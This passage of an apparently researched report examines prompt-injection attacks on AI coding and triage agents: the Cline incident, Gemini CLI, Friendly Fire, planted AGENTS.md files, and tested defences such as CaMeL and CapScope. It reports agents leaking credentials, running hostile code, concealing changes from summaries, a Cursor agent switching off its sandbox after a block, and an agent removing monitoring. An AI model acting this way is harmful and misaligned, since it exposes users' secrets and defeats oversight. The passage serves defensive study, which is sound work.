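Khan advised Cline to remove the agent's shell and its tools for editing files, leaving it able to read files and run only the few GitHub commands it needed. With those limits, the title could still have fooled Claude into mislabelling an issue or posting a silly reply, but the attack would have stopped at the second step because Claude could not have run the stranger's code.

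Even a short list of permitted commands can be unsafe if the agent can access secrets. Daelman's team demonstrated this on a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI project, where the agent was allowed four commands. One of them could edit issues, and the agent used it to publish the project's test credentials in an issue. At Cline, the only secret directly exposed to the triage agent was the key for its paid use of Claude. Losing that key would have cost money, but nobody could have used it to publish software.

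Suppose instead that Claude had kept its shell, but the nightly workflow had ignored the cache and downloaded its files afresh. The stranger's code would have run on a temporary machine that could not change Cline's source code. It could have stolen the same key and interfered with issues, but it could not have reached the publishing credentials. Downloading the files each time makes the build slower, but Khan thinks the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes.

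With npm's trusted publishing, GitHub Actions proves which workflow is publishing, and npm accepts a credential that soon expires. A short-lived credential stolen around the end of January would have been useless by 17 February. According to Likhith, Cline already published its legitimate releases this way. But Plate infers from the package's records that Cline had never switched off the older method, so the long-lived token still worked.

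Even if Cline had switched it off, the attacker might have released a malicious version immediately, with a genuine certificate of origin, because their code was probably running inside the nightly workflow, which had permission to publish. Short-lived credentials would therefore have prevented the actual release, but perhaps not a quicker one. Removing the shell or the shared cache would have prevented both.

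Users could also have protected themselves. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes because it lacked the usual proof of origin and came from a personal-style account instead of the automated workflow. Delaying new packages, as discussed earlier, would have worked too. Cline replaced the release within eight hours, so even the two-day delay that StepSecurity's product enforces by default would have been enough.

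### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI triage workflows. Rizwan writes that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Cline also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and npm releases now use only short-lived credentials. When staff revoke a credential, they must now test the credential itself instead of trusting a management page.

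Cline checked every release published between 21 December and 17 February on all its distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version. It told Khan that its slow response was unacceptable. At the time of the post-mortem, it was still setting up a formal process for handling security reports and arranging outside audits.

### A demonstration against Google's triage agent

The closest documented parallel is a demonstration by researchers at Pillar Security. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an agent that Google used to label issues on several projects, including its own coding agent, Gemini CLI. The labeling agent ran in a mode that approved every command automatically.

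The researchers first tested a live Google project called draco. Their issue made the agent post the workflow's secrets publicly. They immediately blanked the text and reported the leak on 16 April 2026. For Gemini CLI, they copied the workflows into their own organisation and showed how an attacker could use an issue to change the project's main code.

As at Cline, the agent started with limited permissions. Google had deliberately kept an access token out of the agent's settings, but an earlier step in the workflow had saved the same token to disk, where the agent could read it. With the token, the agent could start other workflows, one of which had permission to change the code.

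The researchers loosened the agent's system prompt for the full demonstration to test what an attacker could do after a successful injection. Their result is good evidence about what the agent's permissions allowed, but weaker evidence about how easily an injection would have succeeded against the original prompt. The draco test partly fills that gap because it used Google's live workflow. Lisichkin adds that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but complied with his team's request because it never mentioned secrets. This fits what Ye and colleagues call attack memorisation.

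Google disabled the workflow on several projects on 17 April and released corrected software on 24 April. Previously, the agent's automatic mode ignored a maintainer's list of allowed commands. The corrected version enforces the list. Lisichkin warns that the list protects nothing if it includes a command that can read any file.

Neither company's fix applies to workflows that other people wrote. In August 2026, SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reported that Novee Security had demonstrated similar attacks on workflows using Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Novee found comparable settings in more than 100 public projects, whose maintainers would have to review the permissions themselves.

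## Coding agents that run hostile code they were asked to inspect

The agent at Cline was sorting bug reports when it read a stranger's text. Developers also ask coding agents whether suspect code is safe to use. An AI scanner that misjudges the code only returns a false verdict, but a coding agent usually has a shell, so it can run the hostile code during the review.

### The Friendly Fire demonstration

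*Double Agents*, published by the AI Now Institute on 8 July 2026, presents an attack that researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf call Friendly Fire. They copied geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a hostile program along with documentation that made running it look like a routine check. Nothing in geopy's own code used the program. They then asked a coding agent to test the security of the modified copy. The agent read the documentation and ran the program, which gave the attacker remote code execution.

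The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. The researchers used Claude Code versions 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 and Codex version 0.142.4, on Linux, without extra tools or settings files. Claude Code was in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review", modes in which a classifier approves many actions that would otherwise wait for a person. Users have to turn these modes on, according to The Hacker News's *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into Running It* (2026). In the successful runs, the classifier did not stop the program.

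AI Now Institute reports that the researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", without giving the number of trials or a success rate. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work on all four models, but not how often it works or which model is least vulnerable.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files were not part of the published geopy. In others, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models ran the program anyway. Better detection would not have helped in those runs, because the agent had already found a good reason to stop, but nothing required it to.

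The researchers conclude that no model update can fix the problem. One attack tested on four models is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also acknowledge that Claude Code had caught a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of another library told agents to delete code. A later model might well catch this attack too, but without a success rate there is no baseline for measuring improvement.

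### How a review turns into execution

Programmers commonly read unfamiliar code before running it, which is safe because reading code doesn't execute it. But "security testing" can cover much more than reading. A human tester might also run the project's own checks, preferably on a computer that doesn't hold their passwords.

Many ordinary steps in a review can run code chosen by the project's author:

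| Step | What can run |
|---|---|
| Reading source files as text | Nothing from the project |
| Installing dependencies | Installation scripts in the packages |
| Building the project | Commands in its build files |
| Running its tests | The tests and any code they load |
| Following its setup notes | Any command the notes contain |
| Starting an agent in a trusted folder | Helper programs named in the project's settings |

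Google Cloud adds starting a debugger and rebuilding a container to the list. Previewing a file can also be risky. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes how the company Forever Security placed a web page inside a project and had the agent offer a link to it. When a developer opened the link in the built-in browser of Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop, the page could read files anywhere on the disk.

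As the discussion of role confusion noted, an agent can know that an outsider wrote a project's setup notes and still follow them as part of its task. According to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), researchers planted a harmful setup step in 500 README files from real projects, and agents sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. The article also gives a higher rate, about 91%, for steps placed two links away from the README. These agents were setting projects up, and an agent asked for a security review might be more careful. Fifteen human reviewers also read three documents each, and none of them identified the attack.

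### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Some project files are written specifically to instruct coding agents. `AGENTS.md`, for example, can explain how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and how the project is organised. Claude Code's equivalent is `CLAUDE.md`. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that agents treat these files as trusted context by design. Without that trust, developers would have to repeat the same instructions in every session.

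Forever Security found a hostile `AGENTS.md` file, an instruction file in the plain text format Markdown, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The customer's coding agent was working in that folder and, following an instruction in the file, tried to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the installation. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) identifies the company's original report as *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026.

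Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a folder it trusts. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. This rule makes sense for a project folder, whose contents somebody assembled for a purpose, but Downloads collects unrelated files from many sources, and a website can save a file there without a click. If that file is named `AGENTS.md`, Codex treats it as instructions for whatever the user is doing in the folder.

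The attempted installation was a real incident, but nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. It could plausibly have come from a website. Forever showed that a web page could deliver such a file, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked the demonstration with a harmless file. According to Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex*, whether the download happens silently depends on the browser and its settings.

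Running coding agents in the Downloads folder is apparently common. About half of Forever's customers do it at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code starts from that folder. Forever monitors AI agents, so its customers probably use them more than most developers do.

### Two success rates for two different attacks

Forever reports that its attacks succeeded in over 90% of attempts on Codex and about 50% on Claude Code. These rates can't be used to compare the two products because the attacks had different aims and measures of success.

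| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Found on the customer's computer | Written by Forever |
| Aim | Install and run a package | Redirect the agent's traffic to Forever's server |
| Counted as success | The planted program ran | The agent saved the settings change |
| Success rate | Over 90% | About 50% |
| Code ran in the same session | Over 90% | About 20% |

In the Codex test, the agent changed its own settings and then installed the package before starting the user's task. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real malware only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions also loaded the attacker's command, regardless of the project.

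The changed setting made Claude Code send each request to Forever's server, along with the token that keeps the user logged in. The researchers could then use the victim's account without running any code on the victim's machine. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could also impersonate the model and request commands. Running code within the original session took an extra step, which succeeded in about a fifth of tests.

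News accounts disagree about what the 50% figure refers to. Mynavi News and Clubic apply it to running the attacker's code or completing the whole attack, while Help Net Security and Playtech apply it to the settings change. The second reading fits better with the separate figure of a fifth. Forever's researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, and their comparison of code running in one session also supports that finding. A fair test would still have to give both products the same task and goal, and none of these accounts gives the number of attempts behind either rate.

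### Did the user choose to trust the folder?

AI companies have often treated attacks through project files as something they don't need to fix. The AI Now Institute says Friendly Fire falls outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it informed them anyway. Neither company had responded to ITPro by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*.

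In a related attack reported to OpenAI, NVIDIA's security team built a malicious dependency that wrote an `AGENTS.md` file during the build. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency. That is reasonable here, since such a dependency can already run code, but it applies less well to a file in Downloads, where the attacker starts with only text.

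Anthropic and Microsoft made the argument about trust more directly when they declined Forever's reports on the built-in browsers. Both pointed to the prompt where developers choose whether to trust a project folder. The argument has some merit, because software can't determine whether a developer knows a project's author, and developers have long run build scripts with their own account's full permissions. Someone who knowingly accepts that risk can't reasonably blame the tool for running the project's code.

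Coding tools' trust prompts don't always make the risk clear. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports on tests by the security company Adversa AI, in which a project's settings could start a hostile helper program as soon as the developer accepted the prompt. Claude Code asked whether the developer had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version warned that the project could run code through MCP and offered to trust the folder with MCP disabled, but Anthropic removed that option. Gemini CLI listed the helper programs by name, while GitHub's Copilot CLI did not mention them. All four tools, including Cursor CLI, selected "trust" by default.

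Declining to trust a project may not be practical either. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He gives no data on how often developers accept, but those who need the agent have an obvious reason to.

In several cases the argument fails because the user never made the relevant choice. Friendly Fire used an ordinary README and did not depend on anyone accepting the trust prompt. Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs on a build server. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that Codex's non-interactive mode followed a hostile instruction file before it acted on the user's request. A user who trusted the Downloads folder did not approve files that arrived there later. It is also fairly clear that a user who asks for a security review does not yet trust the code.

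Anthropic's decisions suggest that folder trust doesn't settle every case. It declined Forever's browser report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes earlier flaws that Check Point Research found in Claude Code. They let project files start commands or redirect a session through an attacker's server, and have since been fixed.

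This also weakens Forever's claim that its `AGENTS.md` attacks leave OpenAI and Anthropic with nothing to patch. Forever compares an agent that obeys its instruction file to a browser that displays a phishing page, since both work as designed, but browser makers still block known phishing pages. A harness could likewise refuse to let the model change where its own traffic goes or which programs start with it, regardless of the instruction file. The user would have to make those changes outside the session.

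### Read-only inspection

The simplest way to stop a review from running hostile code is to give the agent tools for reading and searching files, but no shell. With only those tools, the agent in Friendly Fire might still have believed the false documentation, but it could not have started the program. The harness has to enforce this restriction because a written instruction to the model would not enforce it.

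The restriction must also cover the harness. In Adversa AI's tests, the helper program started before the model did any reasoning, so taking away the model's shell would not have stopped it. A reviewer should open the project with its settings and instruction files disabled, and let the agent read those files only as evidence. The reviewer should also turn off network access for the agent's tools, since an agent that can read private files and contact a server can leak data without running any of the project's code.

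An agent limited to read-only inspection can't confirm a suspected flaw by testing it, and it can miss code that isn't in the project. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, in which an apparently clean project led Claude Code to fetch hostile code from elsewhere during setup. Reading every file would have revealed the setup step but not the code it downloaded. A read-only review can therefore wrongly judge a project safe, and someone who relies on that review may run the hostile code.

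### Disposable machines without credentials

When a review requires running code, the developer can use a virtual machine or container that they delete afterwards. Hostile code may still run there, but the environment should contain no passwords, private projects or publishing keys. Deleting the environment also removes lasting changes, such as the Codex settings in Forever's test.

Keeping every credential out of the disposable machine is hard because the agent needs one to reach its model. If the harness runs inside the machine, hostile code may be able to steal the same login token that Forever captured. It is safer to keep the harness and its token outside and send only the commands into the machine. If that isn't possible, a separate key with a low spending limit would reduce the loss.

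Milanov and Khlaaf warn that hostile code might escape, and cite two flaws reported in 2026 in Claude Code's own sandbox. Their demonstration did not attempt an escape, so it doesn't show how likely one is. A more basic failure occurred in Forever's browser tests, where Cursor's sandbox blocked a command and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again. Neither the agent nor the project should therefore be able to change the limits on a disposable machine.

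Hostile code that runs inside the machine could also alter the agent's report or add malicious code to a proposed fix. A developer who copies that fix back to their own computer without checking it could copy the attack too.

### Trust tied to a file's origin

Forever advises developers not to start an agent in Downloads and to read any instruction file they didn't write. Avoiding the folder is easy, but reading the file is a less dependable defense, because the one on the customer's computer was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and the human reviewers in the README study missed every planted step.

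A harness could help by recording where instructions come from. Operating systems already ask for approval before they run a program downloaded from the internet, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. An agent could apply a similar rule and refuse to treat a downloaded `AGENTS.md` as instructions until the user approves that file. This would have removed the advantage the file gained from being in Downloads.

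A download record would not catch NVIDIA's example, where a dependency created the file on the developer's machine. The harness would also have to detect when an instruction file was new or had changed since the user approved it, much like pinning a tool's description. Copied folders cause another difficulty. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack your machine* describes an attack Manifold Security found, which fails when a developer clones a hostile project with Git but can work when the same project arrives in a shared archive or on a USB stick. The recipient may also trust an archive from a colleague more than a cloned repository.

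None of these researchers tested trust based on origin, so its value is inferred from how the attacks work. It would do little against Friendly Fire. That attack's documentation was an ordinary README, and the researchers considered a genuine library that an attacker had compromised or whose maintainer had turned hostile. An origin check would correctly show that the files came from the expected publisher.

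## Defences that apply across the cases and how they fare in tests

Some defences work wherever the hostile text is and whatever it asks for, unlike checking a package name or validating a tool call, which each prevent one kind of mistake. Developers can make an attack less likely to fool the model by training it to give outside text less weight, or by having a second program look for attacks. They can also make a fooled model cause less harm by keeping outside text away from the part of the system that plans, or by limiting what the agent can do.

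### Telling a model whom to obey

The easiest defence to add is a written rule in the system prompt, such as a ban on running commands found in files. According to *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025), Cline and another coding agent, Trae, had such rules, but Cursor did not. Developers can also change how outside text appears in the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes the text to make its origin more obvious, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. AI companies also train models to prioritise system and user messages over tool output.

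Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a multi-agent coding assistant with and without about 500 tokens of written security guidelines. The guidelines cut the success rate of single-message attacks from 19.48% to 2.60%, which would be consistent with a fall from 30 to 4 successes in 154 attempts. For attacks spread over several messages, the rate fell from 75% to 46.88%, or from 24 to 15 of the 32 scenarios.

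That is a large benefit for such a short text, but a persistent attacker still succeeded almost half of the time. Roshan and Nagesh found that attackers got past the guidelines by disguising harmful requests as ordinary coding work, which a coding assistant can't simply refuse. The rates may not apply to attacks that hide text in a README, because those attackers usually can't hold a conversation with the assistant, as the attackers in this test could.

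Written rules can't guarantee how a model will behave, because the model has to interpret them. Jacqui Muller, a researcher at Belgium Campus iTversity, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026. One coding agent assigned another a software migration and told it to preserve monitoring "as appropriate" to a reference version. The second agent took this as permission to remove the monitoring. The wording alone caused the failure, with no attacker involved.

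Training has a similar limit. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge who is speaking by the style of a passage, so a model trained to rank sources may still rank the wrong one first. But training can help against known attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, tested three added defences. Only Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained to resist such injections, measurably reduced successful attacks.

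### Filters and shared blind spots

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that checks the agent's input or output and blocks anything that looks hostile. Developers can add one without changing the agent's model, but a filter adds processing time and sometimes blocks harmless text.

A filter can also miss an attack when it checks only part of a conversation at a time. *RedCoder* (2025) studied conversations that gradually lead a coding model to write vulnerable code. A filter that checked each exchange separately made almost no difference, while one that checked the whole conversation helped somewhat. The test used three small, old models, but the problem doesn't depend on model size, because no single message in such a conversation needs to look malicious.

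How much protection a filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks that the agent obeys. If the agent obeys 10% of attacks, the filter misses 10%, and these failures are independent, both happen in only 1% of attacks.

But the same attacks may be hard for both models. In the following invented example, each still fails on 100 of 1,000 attacks, mostly those with unfamiliar wording:

| Attacks | Number | Agent obeys | Filter misses | Both fail |
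|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 900 | 20 | 20 | About 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar wording | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | About 64 |

More than six times as many attacks now get through, although neither model has become any worse. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for a model that writes code and another that reviews it. Applied to an agent and a filter, let a(x) be the chance that the agent obeys attack x, and m(x) the chance that the filter misses it. If the two are independent for any given attack, then

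P(both fail) = E[a] × E[m] + Cov(a, m)

E is the average over all attacks. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the attacks that tend to fool the agent also tend to fool the filter. In the example, it adds about 5.4 percentage points to the 1% expected if the two failures were independent.

Models from two companies can still make the same errors. Both may have learned from the same public code and had similar safety training, and developers may give them the same tools and prompts. Five models from four companies all invented the same 104 package names. Ghanem recommends measuring the overlap by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. This ratio would be 1 for independent models and is about 6.4 in the example.

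People have shared blind spots too. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that write, defend and test software fail together.

A deterministic check, such as a fixed rule or a conventional code analyser, doesn't share a model's learned errors, but it helps only with the kinds of fault it covers.

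### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system from Google DeepMind, keeps all outside text away from the model that plans the work, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. The design builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update the library geopy to the version requested in issue 42. The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the issue. It might write this plan:

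```python
issue = read_issue(42)
version = ask_quarantined("Which geopy version?", issue)
set_dependency("geopy", version)
```

An ordinary program called the interpreter then carries out the plan:

1. It fetches the issue and labels the text with its source and who may read it.
2. It gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a version number in a fixed format.
3. It labels the version number as coming from the issue.
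4. Before changing the dependency, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call. The policy might require the user to confirm any version number that came from outside.

If the issue also contains an instruction to upload the developer's passwords, they aren't uploaded, because the plan has no upload step and the quarantined model can't call a tool. However, whoever wrote the issue can still ask for an old version with a known vulnerability. The plan would then run as written with a harmful value, and only the policy could stop it.

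*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new branch. The guarantee holds even if an attack completely fools the quarantined model.

It depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a known gap, in which a value can keep its trusted label even though outside text decided whether the program would change it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves limits on how untrusted input can affect the output of a similar planner. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can reject a plan that leaves out a required approval. This check simplifies loops and may therefore reject some safe plans.

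### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. The tasks involved email, banking, Slack and travel, and each model faced 949 attack cases. The table shows attack success rates without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with an extended version called multi-CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
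|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defence, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

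The few attacks that got past CaMeL when it ran in each agent all exploited the handover between agents. In one case, a web page contained an instruction to send someone a malicious link. The first agent correctly handled the page's text as data, but then pasted it into a message to the Slack agent. The Slack agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and planned accordingly. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

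CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data, and then couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary.

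The loss could be larger for coding, which neither test covered. An agent fixing a failing test often can't tell which file to edit until it has read the error message. A plan could include branches for many possible errors, but debugging tends to produce unexpected ones.

*INFUSE* tested a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that work through a command shell. This version set a policy from the user's request alone and checked commands against it, but left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. In 200 cases for each of five models, neither this version nor an adaptation of another permission system, Progent, measurably reduced successful attacks. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it shows that a simpler design based on CaMeL's principle doesn't automatically keep its guarantee.

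### Separate permissions for each coding agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. CapScope lets agents read outside text and change their plans as they work, but limits what each agent can do.

In one example, a developer asks for a fix to a login module's failing tests. CapScope first gives a model the request and the project's file names, but not the files' contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then turns that prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions for the whole task.

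A coordinating agent divides the work between a runner, which may read and run the tests, and a patcher, which may edit the source code. The test output contains a planted instruction to change the key used to sign login tokens, which would let an attacker forge tokens. If the runner tries to follow the instruction, CapScope blocks the edit because the runner has no write permission.

A single list of permissions for the whole task could not stop this, because letting the patcher edit the source code would also let the runner edit it.

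Bouras and colleagues compared four set-ups on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs per set-up. They planted hostile text in places such as a README, an `AGENTS.md` file and the test output.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
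| One task-specific list for all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list blocked familiar dangers, such as access to password files, but it hardly helped because the attacks asked for ordinary changes within the project. CapScope did much better, although it did not make the model harder to fool. The model still tried to carry out the attack in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the attack succeeded in three. In all three, the hostile text was in `AGENTS.md`. Such an attack can work when an agent has broader permissions than its job needs, or when the hostile text influences which permissions the coordinating agent requests for another agent.

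CapScope took more than twice as long on average as a system with no added limits, partly because agents often retried actions it had blocked. Two of its seven failed repairs happened because the initial prediction left out a permission the patcher needed. In normal use, a person could approve the missing permission, but the test didn't allow this.

This is the most relevant test of a separation design for coding, though it covers only one model, Qwen3.5-flash, and five small bugs. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who knew about CapScope might instead get the patcher to do something it is allowed to do, such as add a subtle flaw to the file it is repairing.

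### Isolation, network limits and narrow credentials

CapScope can't check what a project's own code does when an agent runs the tests, so Bouras and colleagues recommend using it with a sandbox.

A sandbox's limits hold even if the model obeys the attacker completely, as long as the sandbox has no exploitable flaw and the agent can't switch it off. But a sandbox doesn't prevent an attacker from misusing the actions it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak data in a plausible-looking message. A coding agent with permission to edit GitHub issues can leak data the same way, as the Gemini CLI demonstration showed.

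Software Mansion's *Security*, a guide to coding agents, explains Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect secrets and send them out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, though an agent without secrets or a network connection could still damage files.

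Each removal takes away something useful. An agent without network access can't install packages. It also can't look up the correct owner of a repository, which was one of the better defences against invented names. A developer could let one agent search the web and another handle private code, but the handover between them would need the same care as in multi-CaMeL.

Narrow credentials limit the damage when other defences fail. A credential should work only for the task at hand and expire soon afterwards, unlike Cline's exposed npm token. Larger AI companies have made similar mistakes. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers attacked workflows in the three companies' own GitHub repositories, ran code on their build machines, and stole API keys and GitHub tokens. The companies had shipped similar default settings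 to their customers, so customers could be exposed to the same attacks.

Isolation and narrow credentials are hard to compare with other defences because studies seldom report a success rate for them. The best evidence comes from tracing real attacks to work out which permission, if withheld, would have stopped them.

### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against this kind of attacker. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The team used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack, and also ran a contest with more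 than 500 people.

The table shows how often adaptive attack programs succeeded against eight defences, mostly in tests where the agent could use tools. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the prompt to separate trusted from outside text | Above 95% |
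| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Look for attacks with a separate filter | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Looks for attacks with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 95% |

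Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The one defence that helped in *INFUSE* was among those that failed in these tests, which makes the *INFUSE* result less reassuring. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and 76% of the time when the attacker did not.

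Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful texts looked like routine business notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger who opens a bug report would usually lack. They could make many attempts, use a lot of computing power and, for the filters, see the confidence scores. The results show that an attacker can break these defences, but not how often this happens in practice. None of the 12 defences separates planning from outside text as CaMeL does. Five of the study's authors also helped to design CaMeL, so they had a stake in the comparison, although their results against the other defences don't depend on that comparison.

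A later contest tested models rather than one particular defence. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included 15 for coding agents. The attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

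Coding agents can do much worse when the hostile text appears in the output of a program they have run. In *CARI* (2026), such attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. The attacks, goals and models differed from the contest's, so the higher rate doesn't show that coding agents became weaker.

### Why a low average does not limit an attacker

A fixed test estimates the average chance of success across the attacks its designers collected, but an adaptive attacker looks for the attack most likely to succeed.

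Suppose a collection has 1,000 attacks, of which 999 never work and one always does. The average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time. Adding more attacks to the collection helps only if they include the kinds that people will invent later.

Repeated attempts raise the risk even if the attacker never improves. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

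1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. The table uses the lowest and highest rates from the contest, the 2.6% from Roshan and Nagesh, and an invented rate of 0.1%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2.6% | 23.2% | 92.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

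At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker needs 139 independent attempts for a better than even chance.

Real attempts are rarely fully independent. If an agent rejects a text once, it will probably reject the same text again, so repeating it may add little. In the extreme case, a rate of 0.5% could mean that one agent in 200 always obeys and the others never do, so a thousand attempts against one of the others would achieve nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

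In the contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the average chance of success stayed fairly steady, which is one of the formula's assumptions. This steadiness doesn't show that attempts against any one target were independent, because participants moved between models and scenarios, and a few skilled ones probably had a large effect on the results.

Many agents may also read the same planted text. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the expected number of victims is 50. Unlike the chance of at least one success, this expected number is the same whether or not the agents fail independently. The actual number could still vary widely from attack to attack if most of the agents use the same model and fail together.

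### Whether layers add up to a security boundary

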